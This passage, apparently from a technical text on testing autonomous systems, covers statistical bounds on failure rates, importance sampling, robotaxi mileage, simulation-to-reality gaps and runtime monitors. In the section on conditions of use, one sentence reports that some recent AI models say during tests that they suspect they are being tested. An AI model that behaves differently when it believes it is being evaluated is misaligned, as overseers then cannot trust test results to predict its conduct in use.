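Littlewood and Wright searched for numbers that would produce these effects, and they take no position on whether real experts ever hold such beliefs. They also prove that the first effect can't occur if the claim is that the system is perfect. In their model, a perfect system always passes, so

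P(perfect | pass) = P(perfect) / P(pass),

which is never smaller than P(perfect). The proof does not carry over directly to a metamorphic suite that gives false alarms, because a perfect drone would then sometimes fail.

A metamorphic suite can raise similar doubts. The hypothetical suite of 360 flights should produce about 3.6 false alarms on average, even for a perfect drone. If it reports none, the tester may have been lucky, or the comparison program may be reading the same log twice, or the simulator may have stopped registering collisions. The tester can easily check by running the suite on a version of the drone with a known fault. If the suite detects the fault, a pass on the real drone is much more reassuring.

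### Passing once and passing every time

A high pass rate can also make a system look better than it is if each test runs only once. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 AI models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 groups of four. Questions in the same group require the same reasoning but differ in names, clause order or details of the picture. Each model answered every question six times.

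The five best models gave the right answer on 96% to 98% of single tries. Kelly and colleagues used the six answers to calculate how often a model would get all four versions right four times each, which takes 16 correct answers. The same five models averaged 86% on that measure, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%.

A drop like this is expected because one mistake in sixteen tries is enough to fail. If mistakes were random, a model that was right 97% of the time would get all sixteen right only 61% of the time. The models did much better than that because their mistakes clustered on particular questions. Still, a score of 97% on single tries does not mean that a model can be relied on every time. Requiring all sixteen answers to be right also magnifies the differences between models. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind on all sixteen.

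The figures don't measure how often these models fail in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had got wrong. People also made mistakes, getting about 91% of the original versions right.

Averaged over the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got right only some of the time, and the other half from questions that it got wrong all six times. Repeating a test can expose the first kind of failure without an answer key, because the answers differ, but it may well miss the second, because a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

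Varying the question helps with the second kind. Among the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the groups with any failure, depending on the model, had failures on only one of the four versions, and the model answered the other three correctly every time. A tester who tried only one version of each question would often have picked one the model could answer and missed the failure. A metamorphic relation between the versions could expose many of these mistakes, provided it allows for changes that alter the right answer.

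## Turning passes into a bound on the failure rate

A company that plans 10,000 drone deliveries a year needs to know whether to expect one failure or a hundred. Passing every test gives the drone an observed failure rate of zero, but doesn't justify believing that its true rate is zero. A tester can still calculate the highest failure rate reasonably compatible with the results.

### The zero-failure bound

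Suppose each run fails with probability p, independently of the others. One run passes with probability 1 − p, so n runs all pass with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ.

The tester looks for the value of p at which this probability is only 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up from 2.996. A system exactly at the bound would average three failures in n runs and have a 5% chance of none. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

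After 300 passes, the bound is about 1%. Bringing it down to 1 in 10,000 takes 29,956 passes, or 42 days of simulation at two minutes a run.

The 95% means that a system with a failure rate above the bound would have had less than a 5% chance of passing. It is not the probability that p lies below the bound. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) describes this kind of confidence as a measure of how far the test challenges an unreliable system, which is close to Mayo's idea of severity. To get a probability for p itself, the tester needs a starting belief about p. If every value of p is equally likely at first, as Littlewood and Wright assumed for the reactor software, the required number of passes falls by just one.

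### What the bound assumes

The runs must be a random sample from the operational profile, which describes how often each kind of situation occurs in actual use. If all the test flights were in calm weather, the bound applies only to calm weather. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knew how to convert a failure rate measured in one environment into a rate for another.

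The system must also stay the same throughout. After a repair, the tester needs stopping rules like those for the reactor software.

To bound the failure rate, the test oracle has to recognise every failure, which is a serious difficulty for metamorphic testing. Passing pairs of runs bounds how often the relation breaks, which may be much less often than the system fails. In the robot-arm study, 41% of failed runs satisfied the relation at the medium tolerance. If every failure had a 59% chance of breaking the relation, a tester would need about 51,000 passes instead of 29,956. But some failures, such as always flying too close to walls, cannot break a relation based on rotation, so passes put no bound on how often they occur.

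The last assumption is that the runs are independent, and the 360 invented drone flights show how much depends on it.

### 360 flights or five formations

Treated as 360 independent runs, a clean result bounds the failure rate at 0.8%. But the flights use only five formations of obstacles. If the drone either passes or fails all 72 flights through a formation, the other 71 flights add nothing to the first, and the tester has really made five observations. The bound is then

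1 − 0.05^(1/5) = 45%.

The truth is probably somewhere in between. A narrow gap between two walls is equally narrow at every heading, so a drone that can't handle it will tend to fail repeatedly, while a random error in a position reading might cause only one of the 72 flights to fail.

To see what lies between the extremes, suppose that a share q of all formations gives the drone trouble, and that it fails in a share r of its flights through those formations. Its overall failure rate is qr, and the chance that it passes the whole suite is

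(1 − q + q(1 − r)⁷²)⁵.

Setting this to 5% gives the following bounds:

| Share of flights that fail in a troublesome formation | Bound on the overall failure rate |
|---|---|
| All | 45% |
| Half | 23% |
| 1 in 10 | 4.5% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.9% |

The tester doesn't know r, so it is safest to quote 45% or change the suite. Flying 180 formations twice each takes the same 360 flights and still gives 180 pairs to compare. The bound is then 1.7%, even if both flights through a formation always pass or fail together. Testers who want a low bound should therefore fly more scenes, with only as many versions of each as the relation needs.

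The result of a run can also depend on the runs just before it, for instance when a drone makes several deliveries in the same storm. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) treats both the chance that a run fails and the chance that it fails if the previous one did as unknown.

### Random runs or chosen ones

Random sampling can seem wasteful, since most runs will be ordinary. Testers more often divide the possible situations into classes and test each class, which is called partition testing. The coverage rules for the drone's state machine are an example. In "Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence" (1990), Hamlet and Taylor compared this method with random sampling and found that the classes usually helped very little, though they helped more when the tester built them narrowly around expected faults. They concluded that partition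 testing, as people usually practised it, had little value as a way of gaining confidence from successful tests.

A small example shows why the results vary. One in ten of a drone's flights is windy, and the tester has time for 20 test flights. Consider two faults, each of which makes the drone fail in 2% of its flights overall. The figures are the chance of seeing at least one failure:

| Fault | 20 random flights | 10 calm, 10 windy | 18 calm, 2 windy |
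|---|---|---|---|
| Fails in 1 of 5 windy flights | 33% | 89% | 36% |
| Fails in 1 of 45 calm flights | 33% | 20% | 33% |

An equal split works very well if the fault is in the class that gets extra tests, and badly otherwise. Weyuker and Jeng showed in 1991 that partition testing can therefore be much better or much worse than random testing. Chen and Yu proved in 1994 that partition testing is never less likely than random testing to find a failure if each class gets tests in proportion to its share of actual use, as in the last column. Gutjahr (1999) added that testers rarely know the failure rates in advance. If they have no reason to expect one class to be worse than another, partition testing is on average at least as likely as random testing to find a failure, and can be up to k times as likely, where k is the number of classes.

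These replies defend partition testing as a way of finding failures, but Hamlet and Taylor's point about confidence still partly holds. If the drone passes all 20 random flights, the bound on its failure rate is 14%. Ten calm and ten windy flights are better at finding wind faults, but passing them gives a weaker bound of 23%, because only ten of the flights tested the calm conditions that make up 90% of the drone's work.

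Scenes chosen by a search are even less like actual use, so 200 passes on them don't give a bound of 1.5%. The passes may be impressive, since the search looked specifically for scenes where the drone would fail, but they don't show how common each scene is.

### Reweighting

A tester can concentrate on dangerous scenes and still estimate the overall failure rate, provided the probability of choosing each scene is known. This method is called importance sampling. Each run gets a weight

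w = (probability of the scene in actual use) / (probability of the scene in the test),

and the estimated failure rate is the sum of the weights of the failed runs, divided by the total number of runs.

Take the drone that misses its pad only when low sun, strong crosswind and heavy cargo coincide, each of which occurs in 1 flight in 20. If the tester makes each condition occur in half the runs, they coincide in 1 run in 8. Those runs have a weight of (1/20)³ / (1/2)³ = 1/1,000. In 800 runs, we would expect about 100 failures, and the estimate is

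100 × (1/1,000) / 800 = 1/8,000,

which is correct. With 800 ordinary random runs, there would be only about a 10% chance of seeing the failure at all.

Ding Zhao and colleagues (2017) at the University of Michigan applied the method in *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane-Change Scenarios Based on Importance Sampling Techniques*. They simulated a human driver cutting in ahead of an automated car, using manoeuvres based on recorded lane changes. They made dangerous manoeuvres more frequent, then weighted the results to correct for this. To estimate conflicts, crashes and injuries, they needed between 2,000 and 20,000 times less driving than with ordinary sampling. The result covers only one kind of accident and a simplified model of an automated car. It also depends on how accurately the recordings describe very dangerous lane changes, which are rare in any recording.

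The method works best if the tester has guessed correctly where the failures are, because the skewed test provides strong evidence about one rare combination and weaker evidence about everything else. Suppose the engineers repair the drone and it passes all 800 of the skewed runs. Flights with none of the three conditions make up 86% of actual use but only an eighth of this test, so a failure in one of them would have a weight of 6.9. The bound on the overall failure rate is therefore about 6.9 × 3/800 = 2.6%, whereas 800 ordinary random passes would give 0.4%.

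The results of an evolutionary search usually can't be reweighted this way, because nobody knows how likely the search was to produce a given scene. A tester can instead use the search to learn which conditions are dangerous, then draw a fresh sample that favours those conditions by a known amount.

### Kinds of failure nobody has seen yet

When random runs produce failures, the variety of those failures hints at how many kinds have not yet appeared. Ecologists face a similar problem when they sample a forest and want to know how many species they missed. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies their methods to software testing.

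The simplest estimate comes from Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good. Suppose that 500 random runs show failures of various kinds, with at most one kind in each run, and that six kinds appear exactly once. The chance that the next run shows a new kind is about

6/500 = 1.2%.

To see why, we can pick one of the 500 runs at random and pretend it hasn't happened yet. It would show a kind of failure missing from the other 499 only if it is one of those six runs.

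The same estimate is useful when there are no failures. The tester can count kinds of behaviour, such as different sequences of states the drone goes through. If an error would count as a new kind, the chance of seeing a new kind is at least as high as the chance of seeing an error. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) therefore uses the Good-Turing estimate as an upper bound on the remaining risk. The estimate could be too low by chance, and unlike a 95% bound, it includes no margin for that.

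The estimate depends on how finely the tester sorts the failures. If "missed the pad to the left" and "missed the pad to the right" count as different kinds, more kinds will appear only once and the estimate will rise. The 1.2% is also a total, so it could come from one fault that affects 1.2% of runs or from a hundred faults that each affect 0.012%. The hundred faults would take far longer to remove.

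### Failure rates too low to test

For an aircraft, a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 is far too high. Littlewood and Strigini mention a requirement of less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours for critical aircraft systems. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA calculated how long it would take to test whether a system has at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets this requirement fails about once in 10 billion hours. With 10,000 copies running at once, engineers would wait 114 years on average for the first failure, and one failure is too few for a precise estimate.

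Engineers can extrapolate how a program's failure rate falls as they remove faults, but reaching a very low rate can still take impractically long. Butler and Finelli tried this extrapolation with data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the chance of failure on each input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the aircraft requirement after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years. Faster testing helps, but for a system that receives one input a minute, finding the last necessary fault would still take 42 years at 1,000 times normal speed.

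Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows down because faults that often cause failures tend to appear early. The remaining faults rarely cause failures, so removing each one makes less difference. In one command and control system, the total testing time rose nearly twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. They also cite data from large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

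A long clean record has the same limitation. If every value of p is equally likely at first, the chance that a system passes its next m runs after passing n is

(n + 1)/(n + m + 1).

After 1,000 passes, there is only about a 50% chance of another 1,000 without a failure. Without other evidence, one year of safe operation can't justify high confidence in a century of it.

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, made the corresponding calculation for cars. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, took the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars are no worse, the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. This is the zero-failure bound again, with miles in place of runs. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. Other claims take different distances:

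| Claim, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than for human drivers (if none occur) | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The estimated rate is within 20% of the true one | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is lower than for human drivers (if it is really 20% lower) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

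The last row gives the distance at which the test would have an 80% chance of succeeding. Kalra and Paddock concluded that, before selling the cars, developers could not show by test driving alone that the cars would cause few enough deaths and injuries.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, returned to the debate after twenty years. They said they had never proposed the fixed limits others had attributed to them, such as a failure probability of 1 in 10,000, below which no claim could be credible. The limit depends on the system and on how much evidence people can feasibly collect, and computers had made very large simulated tests feasible. But when a tester can run millions of tests, doubt about the simulator and the test oracle matters more than the number of runs.

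### What prior evidence adds

In a message quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Lorenzo Strigini accepts the RAND result for anyone whose only evidence is distance driven without an accident. But developers usually have other evidence, such as design reviews, checks of individual components and experience with similar systems. A Bayesian calculation can include this evidence in the starting belief about p.

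Such a calculation normally needs a complete probability distribution, with a probability for every possible range of failure rates, but nobody has evidence that detailed. Xingyu Zhao, Strigini and colleagues warn in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) that when tests produce few failures or none, the answer depends heavily on the details the assessor made up.

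In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only what the evidence supports. The assessor then uses the distribution that gives the least confidence among all those consistent with these statements.

Suppose engineers are 90% confident, before the test, that a drone fails in at most 1 flight in 100,000. They want to be 95% confident that it fails in at most 1 in 10,000. The least favourable distribution puts the 90% exactly at 1 in 100,000, where a good drone is most likely to fail, and the other 10% just above 1 in 10,000, where an unacceptable drone is most likely to pass. A formula by Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, then gives the confidence after n passes as at least

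a(1 − ε)ⁿ / [a(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − a)(1 − b)ⁿ],

where a is the initial confidence of 90%, ε is 1 in 100,000 and b is 1 in 10,000. The required number of passes depends strongly on a:

| Initial confidence that p is at most 1 in 100,000 | Passes needed for 95% confidence that p is at most 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 8,302 |
| 80% | 17,312 |
| 50% | 32,715 |

If the engineers start with 90% confidence, they need just over a quarter of the 29,956 passes that the zero-failure bound requires. They need more than 29,956 if they start with 50%, because the method uses the worst case for the remaining 50% probability. For cars, 90% initial confidence that the death rate is at most a tenth of the human rate would reduce the 275 million miles to about 76 million.

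The reduction in required passes is justified only if the 90% figure is. Salako and Muhammad recommend using structured interviews with experts to set the figure, and repeating the calculation with other defensible values. The experts must base their answer on evidence other than the test itself, or they will count the same flights twice. A regulator who doesn't trust their judgement can reasonably ask for the full 29,956 passes.

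Salako and Muhammad also found that leaving out details can make a cautious calculation too optimistic. They considered software that decides whether to override a driverless car. It can override the car needlessly or fail to override it when necessary. This distinction doesn't matter if the software makes no mistakes. But suppose it makes one after about 900 billion correct decisions (the numbers are this large because the invented target is extremely strict). An assessor who records the type of mistake needs about 10 trillion further correct decisions to regain 95% confidence. An assessor who records only that there was one failure would accept about a thousandth as many.

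A good system might almost never make one particular type of mistake, so seeing that mistake even once is strong evidence that the system isn't good. If, as far as the assessor knows, a good system might never make that mistake, the worst-case confidence drops to zero and no number of further successes can raise it.

Doubt about whether the runs are independent has a similar effect. In another of their examples, worst-case confidence rises at first as failure-free runs accumulate, then falls towards zero. This happens because an unreliable system can also produce a very long clean record during a long stretch of easy conditions, and the method eventually gives that explanation more weight.

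### Robotaxi mileage in 2026

Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles now seem attainable. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, up from 220.6 million three months earlier. At that pace, the fleet would have passed 275 million in early July.

This doesn't mean that Waymo has met the RAND standard for deaths, which requires 275 million miles without one. Waymo doesn't report deaths separately, saying it has too few miles for a statistically significant comparison. A single death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles. The national rate that Kalra and Paddock used also includes motorways and rural roads, while Waymo's published comparison covers city streets. Showing a 20% improvement in the death rate would take 11 billion miles, or more than fifty years at the pace of spring 2026, although a larger fleet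 would get there sooner.

For injuries, Waymo has passed all the distances in the RAND table, and the differences it reports are much larger than 20%:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

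The last row corresponds to about three crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. The benchmarks come from the same areas, and Waymo adjusts them for where its cars drive. These adjustments are debatable, but they would have to be badly wrong to explain a gap this large.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurers' research body, reached a similar conclusion. Its study covered roughly 50 million miles and found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The study is independent, but its mileage comes from Waymo. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* explains that companies have to report crashes but not the distance they drive.

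The mileage also combines many versions of the software, so it doesn't satisfy the assumption of an unchanged system. Waymo argues that this is normal in safety research, and that splitting the data would leave too few miles for each version. Combined mileage is reasonable for judging the service's overall effect on road safety, but it is a weaker basis for trusting the newest version. For example, the school-bus fault arrived with a release in August 2025, so tens of millions of earlier miles could not have revealed it. Waymo evaluates each new release separately before its cars use it.

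Kalra and Paddock asked whether a developer could demonstrate safety before putting the cars into service, but Waymo accumulated these miles after it had removed the human driver.

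## Whether simulated results hold in the world and after release

Before a drone or a driverless car goes into service, most of the evidence about it comes from simulation. That evidence justifies a release only if the real machine behaves like the simulated one, people use it in conditions like those in the tests, and the results still apply after the next software update. If these three conditions are independent and engineers are 90% sure of each, they can be only about 73% sure (0.9³) that a simulated result will hold for the updated machine in everyday use.

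### From the simulator to the real machine

Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021), in *Mind the Gap!*, ran the same tests on a one-sixteenth-scale model car and a simulated copy of it. The car used camera images to steer around an 11-metre indoor track. The researchers made the simulated track from a photograph of the real one and gave both cameras the same settings. They tested three neural network designs, but trained one version of each on real images and another on simulated images, so the two cars didn't run identical software.

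Under normal conditions, all the networks drove 50 laps without leaving the track. The real car followed a less smooth path than the simulated one, with more frequent corrections. Comparing only the steering commands would not have revealed this, because they were statistically indistinguishable between the two environments.

The researchers then distorted the camera images during the drive, using 19 kinds of distortion, such as blur, fog and noise, at five strengths. With three networks, this made 285 tests in each environment. They scored each lap from 0 (no failure) to 15 (leaving the track for good in its first section). The real and simulated scores agreed in 58% of the tests. The real car did worse in 27% and the simulated car in 15%. Changes to brightness, contrast and colour saturation produced one of the largest gaps, with the simulated car completing 18 of those 45 tests without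 failing and the real car only 7.

The most important figure for a release decision is how often a simulated pass turns into a real failure. Of 86 simulated passes that the researchers followed up, 25 (29%) were failures on the real car. Altogether, the real car passed 79 tests and failed 206. The simulated car therefore passed 77% (61/79) of the tests that the real car passed and 12% (25/206) of those that the real car failed, so a simulated pass multiplied the odds of a real pass by about six. That is fairly strong evidence, but some of it comes from easy predictions, such as that both cars would cope better with slight blur than with heavy blur.

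Stocco and colleagues also looked for a way to choose which simulated passes to repeat on the real car. They ran each network several times on the same image, switching off random parts of the network each time, and measured how much its outputs varied. Repeating only the 42 passes with above-median variation would have caught 21 of the 25 real failures.

Simulation can also understate how well a system performs in the world. In 36 further tests, the researchers altered the images with patterns computed to make the networks steer wrongly. The real car completed 14 of these laps and the simulated car only 4, possibly because the natural noise in real images disrupts such patterns.

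### Why the results differ

In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) tried to find out which part of a simulation causes the disagreement. They used another model car and added two set-ups between full simulation and reality. In one, the car moved across a real floor while its software received simulated sensor data. In the other, called mixed reality, the software received real sensor data with virtual obstacles added.

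They tested two driving systems. An end-to-end system used a single network to turn camera images into driving commands. A modular system detected obstacles with a depth sensor, planned a path round them and then followed it. On an easy course, both systems passed every run in every set-up. On two other courses, they failed this often:

| | Simulation | Real car, simulated sensors | Mixed reality | Reality |
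|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end, obstacles near a bend | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular, obstacles near a bend | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| End-to-end, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | not tested | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Modular, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | not tested | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The same simulator underestimated the end-to-end system's performance near the bend and overestimated it in the unfamiliar room. The network had been trained on real images, so the simulated ones near the bend may have made it perform worse. In the unfamiliar room, the real background probably hurt its performance, an effect the simulator didn't reproduce.

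The modular system failed for a clearer reason. Its real depth sensor produced errors that the simulated one did not. When Lambertenghi and colleagues gave the planner the exact positions of the obstacles, the system passed all eight runs in reality as well as in simulation.

The simulated car also turned too tightly on left turns, with a radius 0.81 metres smaller than the real car's 1.79 metres. Using the real car removed that error, but the end-to-end system still failed near the bend in all five runs as long as its sensor data came from the simulator. Stocco (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, concludes from this study that differences in sensor data matter more than differences in how the car moves.

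Mixed-reality tests matched the real failure counts exactly, but this was partly luck because there were so few runs. Both studies also used small, slow cars indoors. Stocco describes newer experiments that distort the sensor data of a full-size Volkswagen Passat, which should show whether the findings apply to heavier and faster vehicles.

### Faults that only some set-ups reveal

Real hardware doesn't always reveal more faults than simulation. Mandrioli, Nyberg Carlsson and Maggio (2023), in *Testing Abstractions for Cyber-Physical Control Systems*, planted ten faults, one at a time, in the software of the Crazyflie, a small open-source drone. They ran the same short flight in an emulator (a program that imitates the drone's processor), on the drone's actual electronics with simulated physics, and in the air. The score adds up the squared distance between where the drone should have been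 and where it was, so a higher score is worse. These are the results for the unmodified software and four of the faults:

| | Emulator | Real electronics, simulated physics | Real flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified software | 134 | 135 | 202 |
| Swapped gyroscope axes | 13,464 | 134 | 272,562 |
| Timing fault in estimating position | 172,849 | 139 | 200 |
| Timing fault in the downward camera's software | 131,575 | 136 | 202 |
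| Slowed system clock | 133 | 135 | 245 |

The swapped axes ruined the real flight but had no effect in the set-up with real electronics, because there the simulator supplies the gyroscope readings and the software never reads the gyroscope itself. A team that trusted that set-up only because it contained real hardware would have missed the fault.

The two timing faults ruined the flight in the emulator but had no effect in the air, possibly because the emulator doesn't keep time exactly as the real processor does. The emulator results still matter, since both faults are in the code and a different flight might trigger them.

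Only the real flight showed any effect from the slowed clock, and the score rose by just a fifth. Mandrioli and colleagues generally flew each faulty version once, so some of that increase may be due to chance. Real flights also exposed a problem that nobody had planted. Four of the 30 flights with the unmodified software crashed immediately, possibly because moving parts inside a motion sensor had stuck. A simulator would reproduce that fault only if somebody thought to include it.

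They conclude that a team should choose set-ups that differ from each other instead of making each as realistic as possible, and that the set-ups can't be ranked in a single order with real flight as the best. This is good advice for finding faults, but to estimate how often the drone will fail in service, the team still needs a set-up that resembles service.

### Scenes rebuilt from photographs

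If simulated sensor data is the main weakness, testers can replace drawn scenes with ones reconstructed from real images. *NeRF-To-Real Tester* (2025) introduces N2R-Tester, which does this for metamorphic tests of vision software. It uses neural radiance fields, networks that learn a scene from photographs and can then render it from new viewpoints.

For example, a tester could photograph a wind turbine, then render it from a point on the drone's route and again from 20 centimetres further left. Software that tracks the drone's position should measure a shift of 20 centimetres, and an object detector should still find the turbine. The developers evaluated N2R-Tester on eight vision components from drones and underwater vehicles, and report that it was effective and versatile.

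The reconstruction may still cause a violation. If the new viewpoint is far from where any photograph was taken, the network has to extrapolate the scene's appearance, and a blurred edge in the resulting image could make a good detector fail. The method also tests only the vision software, so it would not expose the Crazyflie's sticking sensor.

### From tested conditions to conditions of use

Even a perfect simulator only shows how a system behaves in the situations that somebody simulated. The operational design domain limits the problem by stating the conditions in which the system is meant to work. For a car, Stocco lists road type, geographic area, speed range, weather and time of day.

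A narrow domain is easier to test. If a drone's makers have tested it only in winds of up to 8 metres per second, they can release it for use only in those winds. This works only if the drone, or its operator, can tell when the wind is too strong. Similarly, a car that must not drive in thick fog needs a reliable way to measure visibility. Testers should also include journeys in which the weather changes partway through.

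Situation coverage measures how much of the domain the tests have reached. Suppose the drone's makers distinguish four levels of wind, three kinds of light, five kinds of place, and whether people are nearby. That gives

4 × 3 × 5 × 2 = 120

combinations. If the tests include 100 of them, situation coverage is 83%. The figure treats every combination as equally important, so it helps to compare the tests with records of actual use. If the 20 missing combinations make up 1% of flights, a company making 10,000 deliveries a year will still send its drones into an untested combination 100 times.

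Both figures depend on the list, since a suite could cover "daylight" without testing a shadow on the landing pad. Generated images can add some of the missing variety. Stocco reports that image-editing models can turn a simulated road into an autumn, snowy or foggy one, and that this exposed failures in areas where testers had previously found none.

A system may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. Some recent AI models, for example, say during tests that they suspect this, which makes their behaviour in actual use harder to predict.

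### Unknown unsafe situations

ISO 21448, an international safety standard for road vehicles, covers dangers that arise even though nothing has broken, such as when a camera works as designed but can't cope with glare. It sorts situations by whether they are safe and whether the engineers know about them. The aim is to reduce unsafe situations, both known and unknown, until the remaining risk is acceptable.

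The shadow on the landing pad shows how a situation moves between these groups. At first it was unsafe and unknown. The failed landings made it known, and the new vision sensor was meant to make it safe. Engineers can use searches and random variation to discover more such situations, and repairs and fresh variants to deal with the ones they have found. Nobody can count the situations that remain unknown, but the Good-Turing estimate indicates roughly how often new kinds will turn up.

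Koopman argues that rare situations may be so numerous that fixing them one by one reduces risk only slowly. An invented example shows why the number matters. Two fleets each meet a dangerous surprise once per million kilometres. For fleet A, there are ten equally common kinds of surprise. For fleet B, there are 10,000. Engineers fix each kind permanently the first time it occurs:

| | Fleet A | Fleet B |
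|---|---|---|
| Kinds of surprise | 10 | 10,000 |
| How often each kind occurs | once per 10 million km | once per 10 billion km |
| Fixes needed to halve the risk | 5 | 5,000 |
| Typical distance needed to halve the risk | 6.9 million km | 6.9 billion km |

The two fleets look equally safe at the start, and any practical amount of road testing would hardly tell them apart. The one difference would be that fleet B almost never meets the same surprise twice. This pattern is realistic at least for ordinary software, given the very rare faults that Littlewood and Strigini describe.

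One reply is that a few causes can produce countless situations. The new vision sensor alone dealt with shadows from walls, trees and chimneys. If each of fleet B's repairs removed 500 kinds of surprise, ten repairs would halve the risk. Engineers can check whether repairs generalise this well by testing them on fresh variants.

Another common answer is that a car that can detect an unfamiliar situation and slow down doesn't need to interpret it. This helps when stopping is safe, but a car shouldn't stop on a railway crossing, and a drone with a low battery can't hover for long. The approach also requires a monitor that detects unfamiliar situations in time.

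Waymo's injury figures suggest that a service can be much safer than human drivers while many rare situations remain unsolved. The figures are compatible with Koopman's argument, which is about how fast the remaining risk falls, because a low risk can still fall slowly.

### From one version to the next

An update can invalidate old test results even if it seems unrelated to them. For example, a change to Waymo's predictions led its cars to pass stopped school buses. But restarting the mileage count after every update isn't practical, because a developer that releases software every few weeks would never accumulate enough miles to establish a low bound on the failure rate.

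Simulated tests are easy enough to repeat in full. *A Step-by-Step Guide to Creating a Robust Autonomous Drone Testing Pipeline* (2025) sets out four stages: simulation, tests with real electronics, flights in an enclosed space and flights in the field. Its simulators can also replay sensor data from real flights to check a new release. Replay works well for software that only interprets the data, but less well for software that steers, because the recording follows the old version's path. If the new version would turn left where the old one went straight, the rest of the recording no longer applies.

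Hardware tests are more expensive, so it makes sense to repeat those the change is most likely to affect, plus a random sample of the others. If a test in the sample fails, the engineers were wrong about what the change could affect, and they should repeat the rest.

### Checking relations during operation

Engineers can also keep checking relations after release, because a car's network can process two versions of the same image without the car driving the road twice. *MARMOT* (Ayerdi, Iriarte and colleagues, 2023) presents a monitor called MarMot that makes an altered copy of each camera image, runs the network on both and compares the outputs. Only the output for the original image controls the car.

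Four of its relations make the image darker, change its contrast, add noise or blur it slightly, and expect the steering to stay nearly the same. The fifth mirrors the image and expects the opposite steering. If s is the steering for the original and s′ for the mirrored copy, the score is

u = |s + s′|.

If the network steers 0.30 to the right for an image and 0.28 to the left for its mirror image, the score is 0.02. If it steers only 0.05 to the left for the mirror image, the score is 0.25, and at least one output is doubtful. MarMot combines the last ten scores, giving the most weight to recent ones, so that a single odd image doesn't trigger an alarm. It raises one when the combined score is more than 10% above the highest value from a set of normal laps.

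Ayerdi and colleagues tested MarMot on recordings of a small wheeled robot that followed a taped track. They made the robot leave the track by filtering its camera images, by changing its surroundings (for instance with a flashlight or an obstacle), or by giving it a badly trained network. They compared MarMot with an ensemble, which raises an alarm when ten separately trained networks disagree, and with SelfOracle, which looks for images unlike those in the training data. The table gives the share of failures that each monitor caught on the robot's two tracks, using the most successful relation and the most successful version of SelfOracle:

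| Cause of failure | Recordings per track | MarMot, mirrored image | Ensemble | SelfOracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered images | 52 | 35%, 65% | 31%, 37% | 17%, 27% |
| Changed surroundings | 9 | 44%, 56% | 11%, 11% | 18%, 11% |
| Badly trained network | 30 | 100%, 100% | 53%, 33% | 12%, 9% |

A badly trained network was probably easier to catch because the monitor had more time. With that network, the robot took about 40 seconds to leave one track and 20 to leave the other, but with the filters and changed surroundings it usually left within about seven seconds.

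The results were more mixed for a simulated car. The mirror relation caught 54% of the failures caused by bad weather or darkness, while one version of SelfOracle caught all of them with a similar rate of false alarms. For badly trained networks, the contrast relation did best, catching 88% of the failures, while the mirror relation caught 43%. The best relation therefore depends on the system and the kind of failure, and a team has to choose one before it knows which failures will occur.

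False alarms matter more in service than in these experiments, because failures are much rarer in service. On one of the robot's tracks, the mirror relation gave a false alarm on about one normal lap in ten. Suppose a car fails on one lap in 1,000 and the monitor catches 65% of failures. At that false alarm rate, 1,000 laps would produce about 100 false alarms and 0.65 real ones, so only about one alarm in 150 would be real. That might be acceptable if an alarm slows the car slightly, but not if it stops the car.

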